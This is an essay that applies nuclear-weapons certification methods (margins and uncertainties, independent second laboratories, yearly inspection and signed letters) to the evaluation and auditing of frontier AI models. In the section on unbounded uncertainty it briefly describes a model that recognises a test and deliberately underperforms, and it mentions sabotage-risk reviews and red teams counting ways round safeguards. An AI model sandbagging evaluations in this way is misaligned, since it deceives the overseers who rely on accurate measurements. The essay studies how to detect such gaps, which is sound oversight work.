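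The JASON panel, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, reviewed QMU in the summer of 2004 at the weapons agency's request. It concentrated on the nuclear package and heard briefings only from the two design laboratories. The panel judged the method "highly promising" but unfinished (Eardley et al.). It also found that staff disagreed about what the method was, with some expecting it to replace expert judgement and others thinking it couldn't work without it. Most of the failure modes the panel saw had margin-to-uncertainty ratios between 2 and 10. The method clearly affected one decision. A component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so the designers planned a change that would raise it a great deal and slightly lower the ratio of another part.

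The panel also proposed measuring how often the experts are wrong, which M/U leaves out. It counted nearly 1,200 American nuclear tests, somewhat more than other sources do, and estimated from informal conversations that about 24 of them, or 2 per cent, had confounded the people who planned them. The panel had not gone through the records, and suggested that an outside historian do so and that the government publish the answer. It thought the figure probably overstated the risk for today's weapons, which the laboratories have studied more carefully than earlier ones. Even so, if designers misjudge 2 per cent of tests, a calculated assurance of 99.8 per cent, or one failure in 500, leaves out the larger risk.

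A House subcommittee then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the method and its management. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) reports that the design laboratories calculated and combined uncertainties differently. Livermore showed the auditors a single ratio for one key failure mode of a cruise missile warhead, but admitted that its way of combining uncertainties had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to give a single ratio for a gate, partly because the Defense Department might think the method more formal than it was. Neither laboratory claimed to have a ratio for the whole nuclear package. The weapons agency's own science council had seen no evidence that anyone could, even in principle, use the separate margins to calculate the package's overall chance of working.

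GAO also noticed that Goodwin and Juzaitis required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" without defining the word. NNSA had reported that QMU was 10 per cent complete, but its officials could not show how they had measured this. NNSA replied that the laboratories were already using QMU effectively. It also said that their use of different methods was healthy because a result is more convincing when two methods agree on it, which is a good argument as long as someone compares the results.

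Three years later a National Academies committee found that nobody had made an organised attempt to do so. Congress had asked for this third review because the agency wanted to use QMU in certifying a proposed new warhead without testing it. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* shows that in the 2007 assessment Livermore and Sandia took U to mean one standard deviation, while Los Alamos took it to mean two. If one standard deviation for the battery is 12 units, Livermore would report a ratio of 2.5 and Los Alamos 1.25. The design laboratories also defined one of the most important thresholds differently. The committee welcomed variety in methods but wanted common definitions.

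Its more serious worry was that U was incomplete. The laboratories had concentrated on varying their codes' inputs, so U missed numerical errors and physics that the codes treated crudely or not at all. Varying the inputs also relied on an imperfect code to measure its own sensitivity. A senior manager at Sandia, which can test much of what it makes, told the National Academies that quantified uncertainty was still a goal. The committee also warned that careless use of QMU could hide a failure. A design change might improve the margin on yield but make the weapon less safe, and the ratio for yield would not show the loss of safety.

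The committee still considered QMU sound and valuable, and wanted the laboratories to use it more. According to the National Academies' *Summary*, QMU could in principle help certify a new warhead without nuclear tests if the design was close enough to tested ones. The *Summary* also recommended that the laboratories look for ways to quantify "closeness". By then Congress had refused to fund the new warhead.

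None of the reviewers thought the decision could rest on the ratio alone. Experts choose the gates, decide where failure begins, and estimate the uncertainties for which they have no data. Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) insist in a Sandia paper, *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, that QMU is a methodology and not a set of numbers, and warn that a ratio hides how analysts built up the uncertainty. They want decision makers to weigh the ratio together with cost, time and known gaps in knowledge. The ratio is still useful because reviewers can ask where a figure such as "12 units" came from, whereas they can only agree or disagree with a designer who says he or she feels confident.

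### A dangerous-capability threshold

AI evaluators could try the same calculation on a capability threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as a level of ability at which additional safety measures become necessary. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete 50 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks. An evaluator tests a new model, and it completes 30 per cent of them. Unlike a weapon, which has to exceed its threshold, this model has to stay below the threshold, so the margin is 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points.

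The evaluator counts two uncertainties. Sampling uncertainty is 5 points, the standard error for about 84 independent tasks at that score. The other uncertainty comes from elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompts or further training. The evaluator puts it at 12 points, because three weeks of testing may miss a technique that a determined user finds in six months. The two uncertainties add up to 17 points, which makes the ratio of margin to uncertainty 1.18. Combining them as a root-sum-square gives 13 points and a ratio of 1.54.

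| Invented case | Margin | M/U, added directly | M/U, root-sum-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model scores 30% | 20 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Next model scores 38% | 12 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| First model, four times as many tasks | 20 | 1.38 | 1.63 |
| First model, elicitation uncertainty halved | 20 | 1.82 | 2.56 |
| First model, threshold itself uncertain by 10 points | 20 | 0.74 | 1.22 |

If the next model scores 38 per cent and the uncertainties stay the same, the root-sum-square ratio falls to 0.92. The 12-point margin below the threshold is now smaller than the uncertainty, though a report that gave only the score might still reassure readers. By Raboin's rule of thumb, even the first model, at 1.54, would have needed a closer look. The National Academies consider M/U most useful for tracking change over time, for instance to decide when to replace an ageing part. An evaluator could track the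 ratio from one model to the next and begin the slow work on safeguards before it fell to 1.

The calculation also helps the evaluator decide which uncertainty to reduce first. Running four times as many tasks would cut the sampling uncertainty to 2.5 points but raise the root-sum-square ratio only from 1.54 to 1.63. Halving the elicitation uncertainty instead would raise the ratio to 2.56. An evaluator with money for one improvement should spend it on better elicitation, even though running more tasks would narrow the published error bars.

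These two uncertainties match the two in the National Academies' example. Sampling error is variation, which shrinks as evaluators add tasks. Weak elicitation is a form of ignorance, because any ability the evaluator missed is present in every copy of the model. Once one user publishes a technique that elicits it, everyone with access to the model can use that technique. The laboratories' "old and cold" rule also applies here, so the margin that matters is the one for the most capable and best-equipped attacker, not for a typical user.

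The 12 points are also the hardest number to justify, because they cannot be estimated from the test results. One way to estimate them is to rerun retired models with tools and prompting methods developed after their release. Suppose that five old models gained 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18 points, an average of 10 with a standard deviation of about 5. All the gains are positive because poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The evaluator should therefore add 10 points to the score before calculating the margin, and count only the standard deviation as uncertainty from elicitation. The first model's margin then shrinks to 10 points, U is about 7, and the ratio is 1.4. In this case that is close to the original 1.54, but the original method treated a predictable bias as an error that could go either way, instead of correcting the best estimate for it.

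### Whether anything happens at 50 per cent

The 50 per cent line in the hacking example is a choice, unlike a detonator's threshold, which is a physical fact that engineers found by testing. A model that scores 51 per cent is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 49.

Danger may still rise steeply over some range of ability. If an attack has ten steps and all of them must succeed, a model that completes each step 80 per cent of the time will complete the whole attack in 11 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per step it will succeed in 35 per cent of attempts, and at 95 per cent in 60 per cent. The rise is steep but without a sudden jump, and where it occurs depends on whether the attacker can retry a failed step or get help from a skilled person. The threshold therefore needs its own uncertainty, like the detonator's 5 volts. If the evaluator allows 10 points for it, the first model's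 root-sum-square ratio falls from 1.54 to 1.22.

A high M/U is only a reason to believe that the model is below the threshold, unless there is evidence that ties the threshold to harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest working backwards from harm. A company or regulator would first state how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then map the routes from an ability to a disaster and look for the level of ability at which the risk becomes too great. Other industries begin with limits on acceptable risk. American aviation rules say that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

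Koessler and colleagues say that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle a decision, so for now they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. A third option is a threshold on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can count operations fairly precisely, so U is small, but the count is a very poor guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. A regulator who prefers the more measurable threshold still faces uncertainty about how that threshold relates to harm.

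### Who draws the line

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies choose their own risk thresholds. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that technologists in a democracy should measure a risk but not decide whether society should accept it. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies do both and have a commercial interest in the result. They also find the companies' promises too vague to check, because phrases such as "large-scale catastrophe" are neither defined nor quantified. By contrast, the strictest of four standard levels for industrial safety systems allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

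The weapons laboratories only partly meet Starr's standard. Their own experts decide where each gate's threshold lies, and GAO found that they relied heavily on judgement to do so. But according to Raboin, the main requirements for a weapon come from the Defense Department, which negotiates them with the weapons agency and the laboratories. The laboratories can't relax those requirements by themselves, as a company can when it writes its own safety policy and is free to revise it.

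Koessler and colleagues, writing a year before Khlaaf and West, also consider regulators the most legitimate people to define acceptable risk. But they want companies to start experimenting with thresholds, since setting one in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is fine. Governments have partly accepted this. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and governments said they intended to identify thresholds too. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf and West's point about who has the right to decide.

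Khlaaf and West go further and reject general capability tests as a basis for claims about safety, because safety depends on a particular use in a particular setting. Their argument is persuasive for a model built into a targeting system, but less helpful for a publicly released model, which has no single setting to analyse. Their doubt that dangerous capabilities are more than speculation is also harder to sustain now that AI agents have acted against real people in UK AISI's cyber tests. Starr's proposed division of labour is probably better, with elected governments setting the acceptable risk and evaluators working out the corresponding test score.

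Even when a government sets the threshold, a company can influence whether its model passes. Koessler and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk, and QMU shows how easily they could. In the invented example, switching from direct addition to root-sum-square raises the ratio from 1.18 to 1.54, while using two standard deviations instead of one would halve it. Both choices look technical, and a company could make either after seeing the score. For a threshold to be usable, the lowest acceptable ratio, the amount of elicitation required and the rules for calculating U would therefore have to be fixed before the test. The laboratories lacked agreed rules of this kind for years, and GAO and the National Academies both criticised them for it.

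Early company policies did not go nearly that far. In mid-2024, Koessler and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but regulators had not yet used any. The companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to disaster, and paid less attention to how likely that was. The frameworks that Khlaaf and West criticised in 2025 still gave no clear quantitative thresholds. Evaluators can't calculate a margin, let alone its uncertainty, from a threshold written only in words.

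### An uncertainty nobody can bound

Some uncertainties have no obvious upper limit. If a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, its score could be almost any distance below its real ability. Raboin says Livermore enlarges U to allow for unknown errors. He considers an unrecognised failure mode the most serious unknown, because the analysts will have studied the wrong problem and no increase in U will help.

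Eardley and colleagues had less patience with such worries. They wrote that people who invoke "unknown unknowns" leave no option except to resume nuclear testing, and that designers by then understood nearly everything about the weapons at least qualitatively. This was a fair reply from people with half a century of experience with a few related designs, but AI evaluators shouldn't use it, because they have only a few years' experience with models that change every few months.

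Evaluators can instead calculate how large the elicitation uncertainty would have to be to bring the ratio down to 1. In the invented example, it would have to reach 15 points if the uncertainties are added directly, or about 19 if they are combined by root-sum-square. Experts can then discuss whether the model's true ability could be that far above its score, which is easier than estimating the gap itself. If they can't rule out a gap that large, the evaluator should withhold the ratio and say that the test cannot show that the model is below the threshold.

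The JASON panel's idea of counting the experts' mistakes would also take little effort to copy. Before each test, evaluators could write down a range that they expect to contain the model's full ability. A year later, they could check how often users had got results from the model above the top of that range.

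## Independent assessment by a second team

A laboratory that chooses its own thresholds and estimates its own uncertainties can make mistakes its staff do not notice. Since 1952 the United States has partly addressed this problem by funding a second laboratory that can do the same work and does not share all of the first one's assumptions.

### Livermore against Los Alamos

The government founded Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb, and the National Academies add that a second group of designers reduced the risk of groupthink and blind spots. Livermore was to pursue deliberately different designs. Its first few designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, failed. Scientists at Los Alamos were gleeful, according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), an article in Los Alamos's own magazine.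 But by 1960 the Navy was deploying a Livermore warhead small enough for a submarine's missiles.

The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, in which separate teams tried to produce the best weapon for one set of requirements. These competitions were not meant to check another team's work, as a review is, but the rivalry led to some checking too. For example, Livermore researchers developed an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb and began testing it, and Los Alamos showed that the idea was infeasible. A Livermore scientist joked in the late 1980s that "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy," but Teller said that the laboratories needed each other to stay honest.

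Reviews between the laboratories were nevertheless infrequent and informal in those years, and tended to follow failed tests. After testing ended, the laboratories needed a more formal arrangement, and took about fifteen years to find one that lasted.

### Dual revalidation, a transfer and a competition

The laboratories first used the most thorough method, which they called dual revalidation. In 1996 two teams began reassessing the W76, a Los Alamos-designed warhead for submarine missiles. One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in Albuquerque, the other from Livermore and Sandia's California branch. Each studied the warhead's design, test history and inspection records in depth, using modern computing methods, and judged independently whether the weapon still met its military requirements. The teams were not completely separate, because both Sandia groups drew their component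 specialists mainly from Albuquerque, according to the National Academies.

The work identified parts to change when the W76 was refurbished, but the laboratories never repeated the exercise on another weapon. The National Academies date it to 1996 and 1997. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (1999), in *FY 1999 Report*, a review for Congress, say that it took about three and a half years. They calculated that a full cycle through the stockpile would take more than 30 years at that rate. The exercise also occupied the experienced designers whom the laboratories most needed elsewhere. The laboratories were already proposing to replace it with re-baselining, in which a laboratory rebuilds its own simulation of a weapon. Agnew and colleagues objected that re-baselining lacked true peer review, and wanted a faster version of the original exercise to continue.

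In 2001 Livermore took over the W80 cruise missile warhead, another Los Alamos design. No laboratory had previously had continuing responsibility for evaluating a weapon it had not designed. Before refurbishing the warhead, Livermore's staff had to review the whole design and set a new baseline for it. Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times. According to NNSA's *W80-4 Life Extension Program Enters Phase 6.4, Production Engineering*, Livermore and Sandia lead the design of the latest version, while Los Alamos still reviews it and also makes four of its nuclear components. But a transfer brings in a new team only once. After twenty years Livermore has its own decisions about the W80 to defend, and the designers best placed to question them are at Los Alamos.

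The Reliable Replacement Warhead was a proposed new weapon that the government hoped to certify without a nuclear test. Both design laboratories, each with its own Sandia partners, produced an innovative design on paper and in simulation. Each team then criticised the other's design at a large meeting, in front of officials from NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism improved both designs, but the teams could not discuss the objections privately, as scientists and engineers, before presenting their work to the people who would choose between them. The National Academies found that the episode left resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that still existed in 2015. Congress cancelled the programme before anyone had built a prototype, so neither team found out whether its design was practical to make.

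The reviewers at that meeting had the right expertise, but each was also trying to win the competition. The National Academies recommended that NNSA write down the requirements and selection criteria before any future competition, and let the competitors answer each other's technical criticisms before outsiders see the results.

### How INWAP works

The directors of the two design laboratories and NNSA started the arrangement that lasted, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP), in 2008. Under INWAP, each design laboratory assesses the other's weapons every year. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) lists four Livermore teams, one each for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads, all of which are Los Alamos's responsibility. The teams concentrate on nuclear performance but may also look at materials, chemistry or engineering.

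Congress wrote the access rules into law, where the teams are called "dual validation teams". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, as it stood in 2018, a team must consist of weapons experts from the laboratory that does not lead on the warhead. It must have all the inspection and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, and it must make its own calculations and pursue its own experiments. With data on every weapon, a team can check whether one set of physics fits a whole family of tests, which it could not do with data on a single warhead.

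Each team builds its own model of the weapon and runs it on its own laboratory's codes. Bartman quotes Mark Herrmann, who directs weapons physics and design at Livermore, as saying the laboratories "make a very explicit decision to keep those codes separate". They do share hardware. When Bartman wrote, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each had a third of the time on Livermore's Sierra supercomputer. Sharing a properly working computer does little harm to independence because the assumptions about physics are in the codes, and a shared code would introduce the same approximations into both teams' results.

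The team reports to the director who asked for the assessment. The director specifies the questions, receives the other laboratory's answer along with a response from his or her own designers, and uses both in the yearly letter. No funding depends on the result. According to Shalles, a Livermore team first gives a preliminary report to the Los Alamos staff who look after the weapon, so the designers can deal with objections before the team briefs their director. The Reliable Replacement Warhead teams did not have this chance. Current and former directors told the National Academies that INWAP succeeds largely because nobody wins or loses. It is also less cumbersome than dual revalidation, and both laboratories have a working model of every nuclear package ready if a problem arises.

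Keeping the stakes low has drawbacks. The director under review chooses the questions, and a team might go easy on a laboratory that will soon be assessing the team's own weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether this happens, because the reports are classified. The law limits how far a director can ignore a critical assessment. Although the National Academies describe the results as being just for the director's use, the U.S. Code requires the director's report to summarise them and a separate red team, with members from all three laboratories, to challenge them. But the law permits NNSA to set up the dual validation teams without requiring it to, so a future administrator could let them lapse.

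### What reviewers have caught

INWAP is a small part of the reviewing that the laboratories do. The National Academies estimate that each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year, though the figure is rough because the laboratories counted differently. About half the reviews are internal. At the two design laboratories, the rest are split about equally between reviews with reviewers from elsewhere in the weapons complex and reviews with reviewers from outside it.

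Some of the most useful contributions came from people with no direct experience of the work. Sandia's in-house reviews missed a mathematical error its staff had made in a safety signal for the system that arms and fires a weapon. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found the error, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, the two design laboratories disagreed about how seriously ageing affects plutonium. Someone who had worked with nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study the question, and both laboratories adopted it.

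Work on the plutonium equation of state succeeded in a different way. Los Alamos and Livermore had developed their equations by fundamentally different methods and had disagreed for years. They eventually compared in detail where each approach did and did not fit the data, which resolved some of their differences and reduced the uncertainty in both laboratories' simulations. Neither laboratory could have found the disagreement by checking its own calculations, and it would not have existed if both had used the same equation.

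The committee found few cases in which peer review had led to a major change of course, and it gives two explanations. The first is that the teams are good and usually get things right. The second is that much of the benefit comes before the review begins, because designers who have to explain their work recalculate everything and are more likely than the reviewers to spot a subtle mistake. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the value of review hard to measure.

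The committee also looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear examples. This is weaker evidence of good reviewing than it sounds, because without nuclear tests, a flaw in the nuclear package that every reviewer missed may stay hidden indefinitely. A search for missed flaws will therefore find few whether the reviewing is good or bad. However, the committee also judged that a nuclear test would have revealed few, if any, of the problems that reviewers did catch.

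The committee's recommendations were modest. Los Alamos and Livermore had written guidance for their major reviews, but none on when other reviews were needed, who should take part in them or what should happen to the findings. Sandia had good guidance but seldom brought in the outside experts it called for. The committee also reported a worry that Los Alamos and Livermore, the two design laboratories, were becoming too alike. Staff moved between them, and the Energy Department and others encouraged them to share codes and methods of analysis. The committee urged them to keep independent design capabilities with different approaches, which it thought worth the cost.

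### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose two teams each miss a given flaw 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases, so adding the second team cuts the risk of missing the flaw to a fifth of what it was.

If the teams' errors are correlated, the chance that both miss a problem is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each team's miss rate and ρ is the correlation. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 per cent. The second team is as skilled as an independent one and costs as much, but it reduces the risk only from 20 to 12 per cent. With a correlation of 1, it would not reduce the risk at all.

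A shared method can produce a correlation of 0.5. Suppose one flaw in nine is invisible to any team that uses a certain code, and each team independently misses a tenth of the others. Each team then misses 20 per cent of all flaws, and the two together miss 12 per cent, as before. Ten teams using that code would still miss 11 per cent, but a single team with a different code might find the flaws that the others cannot see.

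| Each team's miss rate | Correlation of errors | Both teams miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |

The table also shows that reducing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the risk about as much as halving both teams' miss rates. Halving experts' miss rates is slow and expensive. Giving the second team different methods may be much easier, though a director has to accept the duplicated work.

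Nobody knows how strongly the teams' errors are correlated, either at the laboratories or among AI evaluators. A manager could estimate the correlation by planting known flaws in a calculation and recording which teams found them. Without such a trial, the best guide is a list of what the teams share. INWAP teams share the old test data, some experimental facilities and, increasingly, former colleagues. They use separate codes, which became the most important separation to maintain after US nuclear testing ended in 1992.

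### Second opinions on AI models

Most outside evaluators of AI models have had much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that most could send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can, but could not examine its internal workings or the company's records. Evaluations were usually one-off, under confidential contracts, and developers had considerable influence over their timing, their scope and what was published. When a company later changed a model, it often didn't let the evaluators examine it again.

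There were exceptions. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, outside experts reviewed its safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. Some evaluators working with government institutes had access to internal documents and to the reasoning a model produces before it answers.

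Access of this kind is valuable, but a reviewer who reads a company's risk report can only find gaps in the argument and claims that the evidence does not support. An INWAP team makes its own calculation, so it might get a different answer even where the original argument looks sound. The mathematical error at Sandia got through several in-house reviews that examined the original argument without making a separate calculation.

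The two government evaluators, CAISI and UK AISI, are better placed to do the work from scratch. Both test models before release, and UK AISI says it has worked with industry and with technical authorities such as CAISI on its testing and research. Whether a joint test produces one opinion or two depends on how the partners divide the work. If CAISI runs the cyber tests and UK AISI the biology tests, they cover more subjects, but each subject gets only one opinion. If both take the same subject, agree on a set of tasks and split the running of them, they still produce one opinion, with a larger sample. They produce two opinions only if each designs its own tests of the same ability and finishes them before comparing results.

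A second government team also needs permission to take part. In autumn 2026 the American government was asking developers not to give UK AISI new models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a British newspaper report that the government dropped the request in October. An INWAP team, by contrast, has a legal right to the data.

### The AI Assurance Levels

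Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an outside audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, and at the highest, the auditor should be able to detect deliberate deception. The costs and dates below are the proposal's rough estimates from January 2026, and the later dates assume large investments.

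| Level | Duration | What auditors do | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Test one system, with safety filters on and off, and read a limited set of documents | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| 2 | Months | Repeat some of the company's own evaluations, interview staff, and check that the tested model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Examine any model, record or decision, and monitor changes continuously | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
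| 4 | Continuous | Use several teams with no shared dependencies, inspect sites at short notice and check hardware for tampering | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counts METR's review of the sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. Several contributors work for METR and other organisations that carry out such assessments, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. The scale is still useful because it lists what audits at each level cannot detect. A level 1 audit, for instance, could miss abilities that require sophisticated elicitation to bring out.

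On this scale, several teams with no shared dependencies appear only at level 4, alongside defences against fraud. The experience of the weapons laboratories suggests introducing a second team at lower levels. The errors that second teams and outsiders caught in the weapons programme were honest ones. Nobody at Sandia was hiding the faulty mathematics, and neither design laboratory was lying about plutonium. A second team with its own methods is worth having even when everyone trusts the company, and it does not need tamper-proof hardware. Two level 1 audits by teams using different methods would cost roughly as much as one level 2 audit, and they might be better at finding a dangerous ability that the first team's methods could not bring out.

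A level 2 auditor who repeats the company's own evaluations can confirm that the company ran them as described and did not report only the favourable results. But if the evaluations were badly designed, the auditor will get the same wrong answer.

Brundage and colleagues also describe mistakes that a second team would share with the first even if it used different methods. A company has many models, including internal versions and custom versions for particular customers. Two evaluators might correctly find that the public version is well controlled but never examine a riskier internal one. Or both might test a configuration that the company later changes by adding a tool or loosening a filter. To reduce these errors, at least one evaluator has to choose what to test instead of accepting what the company supplies.

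### Who could review a frontier developer

The National Academies define a peer reviewer as an expert who is independent of the work but "could have carried out that activity". Outside scientists such as the JASON panel are useful critics but do not count as peers, because they could not design a warhead. By this standard, a frontier developer's only peers are the few other companies that can train a comparable model, and a government institute that has never trained one is closer to an outside critic like JASON.

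Whether an evaluator counts as a peer, though, depends on which activity is under review. UK AISI could not have built the models it tests, but it could have carried out most of a developer's capability evaluations, so it is a peer for those. It is less of a peer when judging whether a change in training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. It would be sensible to give government evaluators the capability tests and look for people who have trained large models to review the claims about training.

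Sandia has had this problem for decades, because no other American laboratory designs the non-nuclear parts of a weapon. It set up a separate internal team whose members serve for up to three years and report to the laboratory's director. It can also bring in reviewers from industry, universities and Britain. An AI developer could do both. But Sandia can test most of what it makes, so it relies less on its reviewers than the laboratories that design the nuclear parts do.

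Rival developers have the expertise to review each other, and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that they are sometimes willing. But the conditions that made INWAP work are mostly missing. Los Alamos and Livermore serve one government, which pays for both and owns the results, and neither gains a customer when the other's warhead has a problem. AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff. A critical report could damage a rival's product launch, and a company that expects its own models to be reviewed next might prefer to write a lenient review. The Reliable Replacement Warhead competition soured relations between Los Alamos and Livermore, even though they had much less at stake commercially.

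AI evaluation does have the advantage that if a rival says a model will help with an attack under certain conditions, a government evaluator can rerun the model to check, so exaggeration is easy to expose. A rival's report that it found no problems is much harder to check, because its reviewers may not have looked very hard. Governments could therefore use rivals mainly to search for problems, much as Los Alamos found the flaw in the X-ray laser, and give little weight to a report that there are none.

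Trade secrets are a further obstacle. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. They also suggest secure test environments where the audited company cannot watch the tests. Engineers on leave from one developer could work in a clean team under a government evaluator, with restrictions on what they do when they return.

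Someone would still have to fill the role of INWAP's director. Reviewers who report only to the developer's chief executive may speak frankly, but the public has to trust the executive to act on what they say. If they report directly to a regulator, the developer has reason to dispute every finding. INWAP's sequence is a workable compromise. The technical staff see the criticism first and can respond, the person responsible receives both the criticism and the response, and a summary goes to the government even if the reviewed organisation objects.

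### Two evaluators with one benchmark

Two evaluators who run the same benchmark on the same model will catch each other's mistakes, such as setting up the software wrongly or giving the model too little time. But neither can discover that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. On that question, which matters most, a second evaluator adds little, just as a second laboratory adds little by running the same code on a different computer.

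AI evaluators are already beginning to use the same tools. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists among UK AISI's successes that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its evaluation tools, and that ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. For most purposes this is a success, because new institutes can start work sooner and their results are easier to compare. But observers of the weapons laboratories worried about the same trend there, where codes, staff and habits of analysis were converging for equally good reasons.

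Evaluators can avoid this and still share some tools. The laboratories share a supercomputer and an archive of test data but keep their codes separate. CAISI and UK AISI could likewise share computing power, secure facilities and records of past incidents, while each writes its own tasks, develops its own elicitation methods and decides how to score answers. If both use the same AI model to grade the results, the grader's mistakes will appear in both reports. Some common tasks are still worth keeping, so that when the two evaluators disagree, they can find out whether the tests or the testers caused the difference.

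Separate work also lets evaluators estimate how much both teams have missed. Suppose that one team finds 12 ways round a model's safeguards, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of all the ways round. The total would then be about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20, and since the teams have found 16 between them, about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The method assumes that the two samples are independent, so if the teams think alike, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of what remains will be too low. If the lists were identical, the estimate would be zero, whether the teams had found everything or had only looked in the same places.

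## Yearly inspection and the directors' signed letters

Every August, Livermore's teams tell the director of Los Alamos what they think of Los Alamos's weapons, and by the end of September the director must sign a letter about those weapons. The letter follows a year of inspections, drafts and arguments, most of it on a fixed timetable. AI developers have also begun to publish long assessments of their own models, and outsiders have begun to review them, but so far the developers largely decide what the assessments cover.

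### Taking weapons apart

The year's new evidence comes largely from surveillance, the inspection of weapons taken from the active stockpile. Staff select weapons at random, take them apart, inspect them, and test them in laboratories or in flight, according to a 2007 GAO review. Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'*, on the 2025 assessment, reports that at least one weapon of each type goes through the Pantex Plant in Texas. Sandia does most of its own testing in a laboratory on the same site and at a range in Nevada, according to Sandia Lab News' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons' reliability* (2023). None of these tests produces a nuclear explosion.

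One of Sandia's newer machines, the "superfuge", applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock to a part at once. Laura McGill, Sandia's director, explains that hardware reacts differently when the stresses are combined. The same may be true of AI models. An evaluator who tests a model separately with good tools, with more time and with a skilled user could still underestimate what it does with all three together.

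Random sampling finds common faults much sooner than rare ones. If a tenth of the stockpile has a fault, inspecting one weapon gives a 10 per cent chance of finding it, by the same arithmetic as for explosive tests. Inspectors would need to examine 22 weapons for a 90 per cent chance, or 45 if the fault affected only one weapon in twenty. Sandia's "at least one" allows for larger samples, and results accumulate over the years, but a rare fault could still go unnoticed for a long time.

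When inspectors find an anomaly that might affect a weapon's safety, security, reliability or performance, the laboratory opens a significant finding investigation. Investigators determine the cause, assess the effect on the weapon and recommend a remedy if one is needed. Shalles lists three kinds of cause: manufacturing defects ("birth defects"), design flaws and ageing. Knowing the cause also helps investigators judge how many weapons have the problem. A manufacturing defect may be confined to one batch, a design flaw affects every weapon of the type, and an ageing problem may appear later in younger weapons.

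Since the defence act for fiscal year 2014, Congress has required the directors to summarise these investigations in their letters. The summary must include every investigation that was active during the year, so a director can't wait for a reassuring answer before reporting one. GAO found that limited capacity at Pantex had created a backlog of inspections, and that the laboratories had described in their reports how it affected what they knew about the weapons.

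### From the first draft to Congress

Shalles set out the Los Alamos calendar in 2020:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | NNSA tells the laboratory what its reports must contain and when they are due |
| February | The director appoints the red team |
| Mid-March | Los Alamos managers review the first draft on each weapon type |
| April | NNSA, the other laboratories and joint groups of military and laboratory staff review the second draft; Livermore's teams give Los Alamos staff their preliminary findings |
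| June | Strategic Command, which is responsible for using the weapons, holds a meeting on the whole stockpile |
| July | Deputy directors review the last draft, and the laboratory issues the final reports |
| August | The red team reports, and Livermore's teams brief the director |
| By 30 September | The director signs the letter |
| By 1 December | The head of Strategic Command signs a separate letter |
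| By 1 February | The Secretaries of Energy and Defense send the letters and their own report to the President |
| By 15 March | The President forwards everything to Congress |

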